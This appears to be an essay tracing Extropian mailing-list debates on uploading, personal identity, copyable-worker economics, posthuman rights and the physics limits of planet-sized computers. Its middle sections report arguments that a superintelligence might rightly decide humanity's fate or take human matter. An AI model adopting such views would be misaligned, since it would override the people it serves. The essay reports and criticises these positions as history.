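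*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Sandberg contributed to the report, and on the project's website he calls it the most useful quantitative update he has seen on the roadmap. In 1999 he had asked for "better data, better models and better computers", and of the three, computers have improved the most.

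### Whether the upload is you

People who agreed about all of this could still disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. On the *pattern* view, a person is a certain organisation of memories, habits and ways of thinking, so anything that continues that organisation is the same person. On the *body* view, a person is a particular physical organism, and an upload is at best a very good copy.

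If a scan leaves the brain unharmed, the body view implies that the person is still lying on the table and the upload is somebody new. The pattern view implies that both continue the person, at least until their experiences diverge. If the scan destroys the brain, the person dies on the body view but survives as the upload on the pattern view.

In June 2002 Christofer Bullsmith raised the subject on the list, describing himself as a physical system and "not an information processing capability". Sandberg (2002) called it a perennial topic and wished somebody would write a FAQ from the archives. He thought neither side could sway the other, because arguments that make sense on one view of identity have no force on the other. Members were also arguing about the difference between a simulation and an emulation, and about whether an emulation would have qualia, the felt qualities of experience.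 Even if they settled those questions, he expected them to disagree about what counts as "me", which he considered "a matter of personal preference" rather than truth.

He himself preferred the pattern, or rather a process. In *Living Forever*, Sandberg (2001) had answered the objection that an immortal would slowly change into a stranger, and so die anyway. He said that he had once been something very different himself, and that a person can keep an identity "and yet become something different".

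His diagnosis of the deadlock seems right, but his solution favours his own side. People who hold the body view think a destructive scan kills the patient, whatever the patient prefers, so calling the matter a preference rejects their view. The solution also works better for private decisions than for public ones, because a court would still have to decide which copy owns the original person's house.

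Three years earlier, Sandberg had been more hopeful about what evidence could settle. Moss had asked what identity is and whether a high-level model of a brain would preserve subjective experience. Sandberg replied that the experiments leading up to uploading would answer many such questions, and that the final answer would come when you uploaded yourself "and a certain digital mind begins to experience whatever it experiences".

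That last experiment would settle less than he implied. Even if the upload were a new person, it would remember lying down for the scan and would say it was the same person. It might learn that digital minds have experiences, but it could not prove this to anyone outside. As a functionalist, Sandberg thought that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of, so he already expected digital minds to have experiences.

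Sandberg and Bostrom are more careful in the roadmap, where they list three achievements beyond an accurate model of an individual brain: filling that person's social role, having the same kind of conscious experience, and being the same person. Old friends could test the first by talking to the emulation. The other two require philosophical criteria, and Sandberg and Bostrom set all three aside. They note that even a perfect material copy of a brain would meet every criterion except, possibly, personal identity. A more detailed model would therefore not end the dispute.

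### What copying does to wages

If a computer can run one copy of a person, it can run many. In *If Uploads Come First*, first published in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) worked out how this would change an economy if uploading arrived before human-level AI. A new copy needs no childhood or schooling, so the number of trained workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

His example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its own hardware. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and she would find life worth living on $20,000 after loan payments. She has reason to keep agreeing until competition among the copies has pushed the wage down to about $20,000. Even if most uploads refused to live like that, copies of a few willing ones could fill the profession.

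Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. People who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could stop working and still get richer, so he advised readers to diversify. Those who had only their labour to sell would lose unless governments taxed uploads and compensated them, and he admitted that political systems often fail to reach such bargains.

The argument also bears on identity. Hanson imagined a risky venture in which a copy will probably run out of money and lose its computer. Some people would see this as death, and others as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much. He expected the second group to take more of the profitable chances, make more copies and eventually predominate. If he is right, competition would select for one answer to what Sandberg called a matter of personal preference.

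Hanson took part in the 2007 workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite his article in the roadmap when they write that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense". They thought this impact worth studying even if it was unlikely, but the workshop avoided social and economic questions. Hanson's condition now looks unlikely to hold, since AI is far ahead of brain emulation. But his point about wages applies to any workers that are cheap to copy, including AI systems.

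### Growing into something greater, or giving way to it

Sandberg thought people had a responsibility to make sure the future turned out well. In November 1997 Brent Allsop told the list not to worry about whether the future would need humans, because gods and machines would be waiting to serve any need people had. Sandberg asked whether anyone could guarantee that. He didn't believe that robots would peel grapes for everyone or that humans would lose an evolutionary race, but he noted that even the pleasant outcome might leave people as pets, which "doesn't appeal to our sense of dignity".

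Sandberg proposed focusing on intelligence amplification, making people smarter instead of building a separate mind. Simple versions of the tools already existed, such as hypertext, software agents, expert systems and drugs that might sharpen thinking, and implants and uploading could follow. These tools would be useful immediately and might lead to a superintelligence with humans and human culture as integral parts. He accepted that the human part might eventually become insignificant compared with the rest, but thought it would remain.

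Sandberg's view of identity explains why even an insignificant remnant could be worth something, although he did not spell this out in that post. If a person is a process that can change a great deal and remain the same person, then a continuous path from humans to posthumans preserves something even if the posthumans look nothing like the humans they came from. A separately built AI would have no such connection to humans.

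In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained what it meant to give his first allegiance to the Singularity. He was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He reasoned that all earlier generations had died, and that some generation would have to face the choice sooner or later.

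A member who signed himself den Otter wanted to reach superintelligence by gradually augmenting and uploading humans, much as Sandberg did. Yudkowsky replied, "Too damn slow." He argued that a single round of neurological enhancement would take a decade or more, because it would have to start in infancy, and he could not rely on the world surviving that long. He also trusted humans even less than AIs, and expected the first enhanced humans to build AIs themselves, since he thought designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one.

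In December Paul Hughes asked Yudkowsky whether he would prefer the higher intelligence to grow out of people or to come from outside. Yudkowsky (1998) said it made no difference to him: "What matters is that the intelligence exist." He argued for haste because technology keeps lowering the resources needed to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology could do it. Four days later Hughes quoted a clarification in which Yudkowsky said he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He would leave the decision to superintelligence and accept the answer even if it meant death, though he would not mind if people could grow "slowly and unhurriedly" into Powers.

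Yudkowsky was right about the order of events, since AI has improved much faster than any method of enhancing the brain. That makes Sandberg's route harder to take, but it does not make the outcome of the AI route any safer. Yudkowsky's case for letting an AI decide depended on his confidence that superintelligences would be ethical, which he later abandoned.

### The right to stay as you are

In May 2001 Robert Bradbury argued that if a transcendent AI appeared, it would be "moderately to extremely unextropian" to try to preserve yourself, because the AI could make far better use of your matter and energy than you could. He grouped anyone who refused to give them up with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called for limits on dangerous research. Bradbury called this the "Extropians Dilemma" and challenged the list to justify running a human mind when something more efficient was available.

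Sandberg (2001) argued that the aim of extropy was to increase value, not to fight entropy. Turning off all the stars and freezing the universe would fight entropy, but it would be "exceedingly boring". He also argued that value does not fit on a single scale. Nobody can say that one superintelligence is worth a billion humans, only that a superintelligence and a human together are worth more than either alone. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

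Bradbury had compared a superintelligence plus a human with a slightly larger superintelligence that had absorbed the human's atoms, rather than with the same superintelligence alone. A partial order need not rank those two, so Sandberg's second step matters more. He argued that as long as agents disagree about what is valuable, the best system gives each of them the greatest freedom to pursue it, including the right to continue existing. He borrowed this idea from liberal and libertarian writers and proposed extending it into "posthuman rights" for anything that counts as an ethical subject. He called his argument a rough sketch, and it does not explain why a far stronger mind would respect the rights of a weaker one.

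Sandberg added that when Joy said "I won't do that", he meant that nobody should, whereas a liberal transhumanist could say the same and still let others go ahead. In Sandberg's view, even an enthusiast who wanted only immortality, beauty and creative power, "something akin to a Greek god", had no duty to want more.

The "Incomplete Singularity" thread of October 2000 included a discussion of people who wanted none of this. One message, apparently Sandberg's own, suggested that ethical posthumans would want those who stayed behind to do so because of their values, not from habit or bad information. The posthumans would therefore try to give them an unbiased picture of what they were missing. Adrian Tymes later asked how anyone could show that these people had chosen freely, rather than simply failed to understand, if none of them could understand the way forward.

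Sandberg answered that ignorance has several levels. Some people have a fact wrong, and others have never had a chance to ask questions. Harder cases are people whose preconceptions force all new information into a familiar pattern. The hardest are people who choose which sources to consult and what to accept based on their values. He wrote that it was hard to say where education ends and coercion begins, but that this was not a question to "shrink back from".

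He did not say where he would draw the line, and his last case shows why that is difficult. A teacher can correct a factual error without changing a person's values. But if those values lead the person to reject the information, the teacher can get it accepted only by changing the values that the person's choice was supposed to express.

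## Jupiter brains and the physical limits on posthuman minds

Arguments about the rights of posthumans depend on guesses about what posthumans would want, but Sandberg also looked for conclusions that didn't. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), he argued that physical laws constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology", because any mind has to store information, move it and get rid of heat. Hanson (1999) announced the paper to the list on 28 December in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, but members had been discussing an earlier version since at least that summer.

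The paper's subtitle, "Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains", uses the list's name for planet-sized computers. Sandberg traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had suggested turning Jupiter's mass into computers to run versions of himself. The joke was that nine out of ten people in the future would be Keith. A Jupiter brain might house one enormous mind or a whole society of uploads.

### How much a mind can store

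Sandberg's favourite limit was the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. In November 1996 he used it to argue that nothing can grow exponentially for ever. A civilisation cannot expand faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows at most as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. Another member offered to concede until he knew what the bound was. "NO!" Sandberg replied, and told him never to believe something because it came "with confidence and in scientese".

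He then explained it. Quantum uncertainty makes very similar states of a system impossible to tell apart. A limited region with a limited amount of energy therefore has a limited number of distinguishable states, and can store only so much information. For a sphere of radius R and total energy E, the bound is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. If all the energy is in the form of mass, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. A single hydrogen atom could hold about two million bits.

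No known material comes close. *Matrioshka Brains*, course notes based partly on Sandberg's paper, gives 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre for diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like form of carbon that Drexler's assemblers would make. That is roughly one bit for every 180 atoms. The notes give 10³⁰ for the crushed matter in a white dwarf and 10⁴⁰ for that in a neutron star. Sandberg had suggested in 1998 that the step from ordinary matter to nuclear densities might be a real barrier, because nuclear matter is so unstable under everyday conditions.

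The bound does rule out a Singularity in which growth becomes infinite on a particular date. In October 1997 Sandberg pointed out that a finite store of information cannot produce such a "vertical asymptote". Yudkowsky's sum, in which computers become infinitely fast after four years, must therefore break down before the four years are up. But the bound is so high that an AI could improve enormously, and very quickly, before coming near it.

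Processing speed has a similar limit. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) cites the Margolus–Levitin theorem of 1998, which limits a quantum system with energy E to 4E/h steps per second, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied such limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all its mass as energy for computation, it would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it would resemble a small thermonuclear explosion.

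### Heat

Heat is a much tighter constraint. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit at absolute temperature T releases at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost distinction has to end up somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms. At room temperature the cost is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and at 3 degrees above absolute zero it is a hundredth of that.

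Erasing one bit releases very little heat, but a planet-sized computer would have a great many bits. In May 1999 one list member used Drexler's figures to estimate that a Jupiter brain 100,000 km across could perform around 10⁴⁹ instructions per second. If each instruction erased a single bit at room temperature, the machine would give off as much heat as 75 suns.

Reversible computing can avoid the minimum energy use that Landauer's limit sets for erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, and if the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The computer can then work out an answer, copy it and run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. Real devices still lose some energy to friction or resistance.

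When Sandberg proposed this solution in June 1998, the physicist Michael Nielsen thought it was unlikely to work, because the reversible designs he knew had higher error rates. This is a serious objection, since correcting errors means erasing the bits that record them. But in 2022 Nielsen called the finished paper "wonderful" and said he had been one of its referees.

Whatever heat remains has to reach the surface. Sandberg worked through this in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* If each cubic metre produces P watts, a sphere produces 4πR³P/3 in total. Its surface can radiate 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Setting the two equal gives the largest sphere that can cool itself:

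R = 3σT⁴ / P.

A sphere that produced 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of at most 29 cm, even with its surface at 3,600 K, about the temperature at which Sandberg expected molecular matter to melt. The limit is 2 km at the human brain's power density and 470 metres for logic built from quantum dots, tiny structures that confine single electrons.

In reversible logic, energy use falls with the square of the speed, so running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat by a factor of about a thousand and allows a sphere with a radius of 470 km. This sphere does about thirty million times as much computing in total as the smaller, full-speed one, but it needs a billion times as much material. Slow computing is therefore useful when matter is plentiful and results aren't needed quickly.

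Pumps can carry heat out faster, but they fill the interior with pipes. Once a pumped system is large enough, the space left for computing grows only with the square of the radius. Bradbury was more pessimistic, and told the list in December 1999 that a planet-sized computer would spend more than 99.999% of its power on circulating coolant. His estimate assumed something like Drexler's hot, fast nanocomputers, so it is weaker evidence against a cold, slow design.

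### Zeus

Sandberg's cold design, Zeus, is a nearly solid ball of diamondoid with reversible quantum dot circuits for processing and molecular storage. A separate shell around the ball protects it from radiation and carries radiators that release heat into space. Fusion reactors outside the shell supply power. In August 1999 Sandberg told the list that planet-sized computers would probably need orbiting cooling fins, since heat grows with volume and cooling only with surface area. For Zeus he had "simply assumed" a reflective shield on the side facing the nearest star.

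Descriptions of Zeus as "a 9,000 km sphere" don't specify radius or diameter, but the figure must be the radius. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives a diameter of 18,000 km and a mass 1.8 times the Earth's, which imply a density of 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, the same as diamond. With that mass and a diameter of only 9,000 km, Zeus would be denser than any metal.

Zeus is close to the largest size that diamondoid allows. The course notes put the limit at about 10,000 km, where the pressure at the centre matches the energy that holds the material's bonds together. A simple estimate for Zeus gives a central pressure of 1.4 million atmospheres. Building it would also require nearly two Earth masses of carbon, which Sandberg proposed to take from the cores of gas giants or from stars.

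Sandberg put this ball's processors and memory in a "cortex" only 1.35 km thick at the surface, about 0.05% of the volume. Optical links fill the rest, because wiring grows faster than volume. If a ball packed with processors doubles in radius, it can hold eight times as many. If each processor keeps the same number of long-distance links, and these are now twice as long, the wiring needs sixteen times the space. Sandberg had already reduced the wiring by letting only 1% of links cover long distances, so that most messages would pass through intermediate nodes.

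A signal straight through the centre takes 2R/c, or 60 milliseconds. For two random points inside a sphere, the mean delay is 36R/35c, or 31 milliseconds. That formula assumes that the processors fill the whole volume, but Zeus has its processors on the surface, where the mean distance between two random points is 4R/3 and the mean delay is 40 milliseconds. Light also moves more slowly in fibre than in a vacuum, and relaying messages adds delay.

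Sandberg measured the delay across a system against the time one part needs for a single step. In a human brain the two are roughly equal, so the brain can act as a unit. In the 60 milliseconds a signal would take to cross Zeus, a molecular device that switched in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds could take sixty trillion steps. If all of Zeus had to stay synchronized, it could run at only about 17 cycles per second, which is slower than a neuron can fire.

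Sandberg proposed a hierarchy in which small groups of processors compute quickly among themselves and exchange results more slowly with larger groups. He later noted that the outside universe might move at a convenient speed for a civilisation built this way, even if it seemed frozen to individual members.

Under the heading "exotica", the 1999 paper also covered stranger machines, including quantum computers, black holes used as processors and networks of wormholes to shorten the delays. Black holes would work as processors only if the information that falls in comes out again, and the networks would require wormholes to exist. Nobody has an engineering sketch for either that is comparable to the one for Zeus, so Zeus remains the most useful of his examples.

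### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) dismissed the planet-sized computer as "an obsolete concept". His main complaint was that it could not use all of a star's power without melting. At room temperature, the bare surface of Zeus would radiate about 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly a billionth of the Sun's output.

Bradbury instead proposed surrounding the star with nested shells of orbiting computers, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. The innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes and radiates its waste heat outwards. The next shell runs on that heat at a lower temperature, and so on until the outermost shell is almost as cold as space. Each shell uses whatever material computes best at its temperature. He expected the design to use 80–90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for a single shell, and to have at least 10¹⁵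 times the thinking capacity of the human population.

A Matrioshka brain could do vastly more work than Zeus, but signals would take much longer to travel between its parts. Bradbury thought the radiators of the coldest layers might have to lie beyond the outer planets, and a signal takes more than eight hours to cross Neptune's orbit. A thought that involved the whole brain would therefore take far longer than it would in Zeus.

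In an exchange with Sandberg on 13 August 1999, Bradbury said he could see no good reason for a civilisation to waste most of its star's energy. Sandberg could think of only one, "that they don't care". He suggested that a civilisation might turn all its available matter into cold computers like Zeus and find that these needed less power than the star supplied. Bradbury replied that such a civilisation must either not want to maximise the information it produces or be discarding its memories, and suggested that it might be "very enlightened".

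Half an hour later Bradbury conceded that something like Zeus might be the best design if its builders cared more about communication than about computation or memory, though it would probably be small because of shortages of materials. The two men accepted the same physics, but the best design also depended on what the builders wanted.

In December, Wei Dai (1999) criticised the nested shells in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*. Dai, a computer engineer, thought it inefficient to collect energy, compute and erase bits in one place. He suggested a single supercooled sphere that erased nothing itself but shipped its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilisation or to black holes for erasure. Bradbury found the black holes "*very* interesting" but defended his shells. He pointed out that reversible computers produce little heat but need extra circuits and time to undo calculations, and that very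 cold ones need huge radiators, which add further delays.

Researchers still use Bradbury's design and Landauer's formula together. *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) calculates the maximum computing rate for Matrioshka brains made of different materials, each running at 50–80% of its highest safe temperature. The results are upper limits because the paper assumes perfect use of the energy. It treats the stability of hot materials as the main difficulty.

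### Physics that nobody knows yet

Yudkowsky thought that attempts to set physical limits on posthuman minds underestimated superintelligence. In October 1997 he issued a "Continuing Challenge" to anyone who wanted to place a physical constraint on the Powers, and promised to refute it. Sandberg insisted that Yudkowsky use known physics or likely extrapolations from it, since otherwise he could always win with "the pink unicorn force".

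Yudkowsky accepted the rule and argued that known physics was full of loopholes. General relativity permits Tipler cylinders, spinning objects that let a traveller return to the past. A computer that could send its results back in time would have no speed limit. He concluded that such limits were practical, and that a superintelligence might find a way around them even if people could not. He said the burden of proof lay with those who believed in limits.

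The example is weaker than it looks, because Tipler's solution requires an infinitely long cylinder. But Sandberg did not claim that the limits had no loopholes. In 1996 he had asked list members how to get around the Bekenstein bound, and suggested letting the energy in a region grow without limit, as it might if the universe collapsed, though neither this nor Tipler's cylinder would be of much practical use.

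By June 1999 Yudkowsky was speculating beyond known physics. After reading a news article, he imagined folding Jupiter brains into pockets of space that are larger inside than outside, like the Tardis in *Doctor Who*, and then folding groups of those pockets into others. In *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains* (1999), he said that humans kept raising the apparent limits by a few orders of magnitude every couple of years, asked whether superintelligences would ever hit a ceiling, and answered, "I don't think there *is* a ceiling."

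He had a fair point about confidence, since physicists have been wrong before. But improving a device brings it closer to a physical limit without showing that the limit is false. The light-speed limit and Landauer's principle have both held up since 1999. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that there is an upper limit to the value people's decisions can create unless current physics is wrong "in fairly fundamental ways".

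Vinge's view that minds beyond the Singularity would be qualitatively less understandable is harder to answer with physics, because we can't infer what a mind stores from a limit on how many bits it can store. When a member asked in August 1999 what a planet-sized brain would think about, Sandberg drew on science fiction rather than his equations. He suggested that it might study the evolution of every kind of complex system, like the goddess in a David Zindell novel, who also amuses herself by testing passing pilots.

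### What the ceilings leave open

The physical limits also don't determine when such computers could be built. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) puts the world's computing power at around 10²¹ operations per second and its power consumption at around 10¹¹ watts. Each operation therefore uses some 35 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature under Landauer's formula, although an operation may erase many bits. Bostrom has estimated that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second, enough to repeat all the thinking in human history in a millionth of a second. Reaching that from 10²¹ would take 70 doublings, or 70 years if computing power doubled every year and 350 if it doubled every five years.

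Energy may slow the growth of computing well before then. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports an estimate by the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues that if computing kept growing at its recent rate, in about a century it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Sandberg later concluded that a Jupiter-sized computer would be "tough" to build and an asteroid-sized one far easier. He expected any planet-sized system to use reversible computing or to consist mostly of storage.

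He also changed his mind about speed. In Vice's *We Should Look for Star-Sized Supercomputers to Find Aliens, This Researcher Says*, he recalls that in the nineties he wanted as many computations per second as possible, but now he thinks "time might be cheap". In 2017 he, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković took this to an extreme, suggesting that advanced civilisations might be sleeping until the universe cools. Because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, they calculated that waiting could multiply total computation by 10³⁰.

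In 2019 Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that a civilisation need not wait, because it can already dump its unwanted information into the many things in today's universe that are far from maximum disorder. They argued that a colder sky would not improve the rate. This seems to defeat the case for sleeping, but not Landauer's limit.

Astronomers can look for machines that are running now. A shell of computers around a star would glow in the infrared with waste heat. Vice reports that Sandberg's 1999 paper influenced a large search for such shells by Matías Suazo and Erik Zackrisson at Uppsala University. A Matrioshka brain would be harder to see because its outer layer is cold, and a Zeus that erased few bits might look like an ordinary dark planet.
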